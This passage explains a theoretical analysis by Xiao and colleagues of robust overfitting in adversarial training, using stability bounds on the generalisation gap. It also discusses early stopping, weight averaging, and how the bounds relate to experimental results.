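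Xiao and colleagues apply this idea to stochastic gradient descent on the exact adversarial loss, which they call the "adversarial surrogate loss" although it keeps the inner maximum. They assume that a change in the weights changes the ordinary loss by at most $L$ times the size of that change. They also assume that the loss's gradient with respect to the weights changes at a rate of at most $L_\theta$ as the weights move and $L_x$ as the input moves.

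The adversarial loss can still have sudden changes in slope. Two nearby sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may have different worst inputs, up to $2\varepsilon$ apart. The gradients of their adversarial losses therefore differ by at most

$$L_\theta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2L_x\varepsilon.$$

The second term does not vanish as the weights approach each other. For example, if the loss is $\theta x'$ and the clean input is 0, the adversarial loss is $\varepsilon|\theta|$, whose slope jumps from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ as $\theta$ passes through zero. Here $L_x=1$, so the jump of $2\varepsilon$ equals the formula's bound.

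Now compare two runs with learning rate $\nu$ on the two training sets. When both runs use the same example, a convex loss and a small enough learning rate ensure that their weights move apart by at most $2\nu L_x\varepsilon$. With probability $1/n$ they use the example that differs, which can add up to $2\nu L$. After $T$ updates, the expected robust generalisation gap is at most

$$\Big(2LL_x\varepsilon+\frac{2L^2}n\Big)\nu T.$$

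At $\varepsilon=0$, this is the known bound for ordinary training. The extra term grows with $\varepsilon$ and with the length of training, but does not fall as the training set size $n$ grows. Xiao and colleagues also allow for an inner attack that fails to find the worst input. Their bound gets worse as this error grows, though only by a constant factor.

To explain robust overfitting, they add a standard bound on the optimisation error, which is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. If $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best weights, the two bounds together give

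$$\Big(2LL_x\varepsilon+\frac{2L^2}n\Big)\nu T+\frac{D^2}{\nu T}+L^2\nu.$$

The first term rises with $T$ and the second falls, so their sum is smallest at

$$T^*=\frac D{\nu\sqrt{2LL_x\varepsilon+2L^2/n}}.$$

Suppose that $L=L_x=D=1$, $\nu=0.01$ and $n=50{,}000$. Then $T^*$ is about 15,800 updates without an adversary and about 400 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. This is the argument for early stopping, though $D$ and the other constants are unknown in practice, so one needs a validation set to decide when to stop.

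The theory also supports two other common methods. Averaging the weights over the course of training halves the bound on the generalisation gap without changing the bound on the optimisation error. A learning rate that rises and then falls can give the same bound per update as a constant rate with the same average. If the varying rate reaches a good solution in fewer updates, its total bound is smaller.

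In experiments with a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy fell faster for larger perturbations, as the theory suggests. The decline was close to linear in $T$ for small $\varepsilon$ and closer to $\sqrt T$ for large $\varepsilon$. Xiao and colleagues leave this difference as an open question.

An earlier stability bound may account for it. For convex losses that need not be smooth, that bound on the distance between the two runs is of order $L\nu\sqrt T+L\nu T/n$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Xiao and colleagues criticise it because it does not reduce to the bound for ordinary training when $\varepsilon=0$. But both bounds hold for the same algorithm, so one can use the smaller. Ignoring constants, the term that is linear in $T$ is smaller until about

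$$T=\Big(\frac L{2L_x\varepsilon}\Big)^2,$$

and the $\sqrt T$ term is smaller from then on. With $L=L_x=1$, the change occurs after about 250 updates at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and about 4,100 at $\varepsilon=2/255$. The combined bound therefore keeps its linear form for longer when $\varepsilon$ is small, which resembles the pattern in the experiments. Since both are upper bounds, the resemblance does not prove that this is the cause.

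Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the weights of the two runs. It is of order $L_x\varepsilon\nu\sqrt T+L\nu T/n$ for some convex losses in the wider class of functions that their theory covers. Different weights can have the same loss, so the bound does not prove that the robust generalisation gap must grow at that rate. Their statement that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ and $\varepsilon T$ is therefore an interpretation of the bounds, supported by experiments.

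The assumptions are also restrictive. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, and a ReLU network does not satisfy the smoothness conditions exactly. Xiao and colleagues give a version for non-convex losses, with learning rates that fall like $1/t$, but its adversarial term still grows in proportion to $T$, so for bounded losses the bound becomes vacuous if training continues long enough.

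If sudden changes in slope contribute to robust overfitting, a smoother objective might reduce it. Xiao and colleagues suggest smoother losses or activation functions, or a penalty on how quickly the gradient changes with the input. Several of them have continued this work, for example in a 2024 paper on uniformly stable algorithms for adversarial training.
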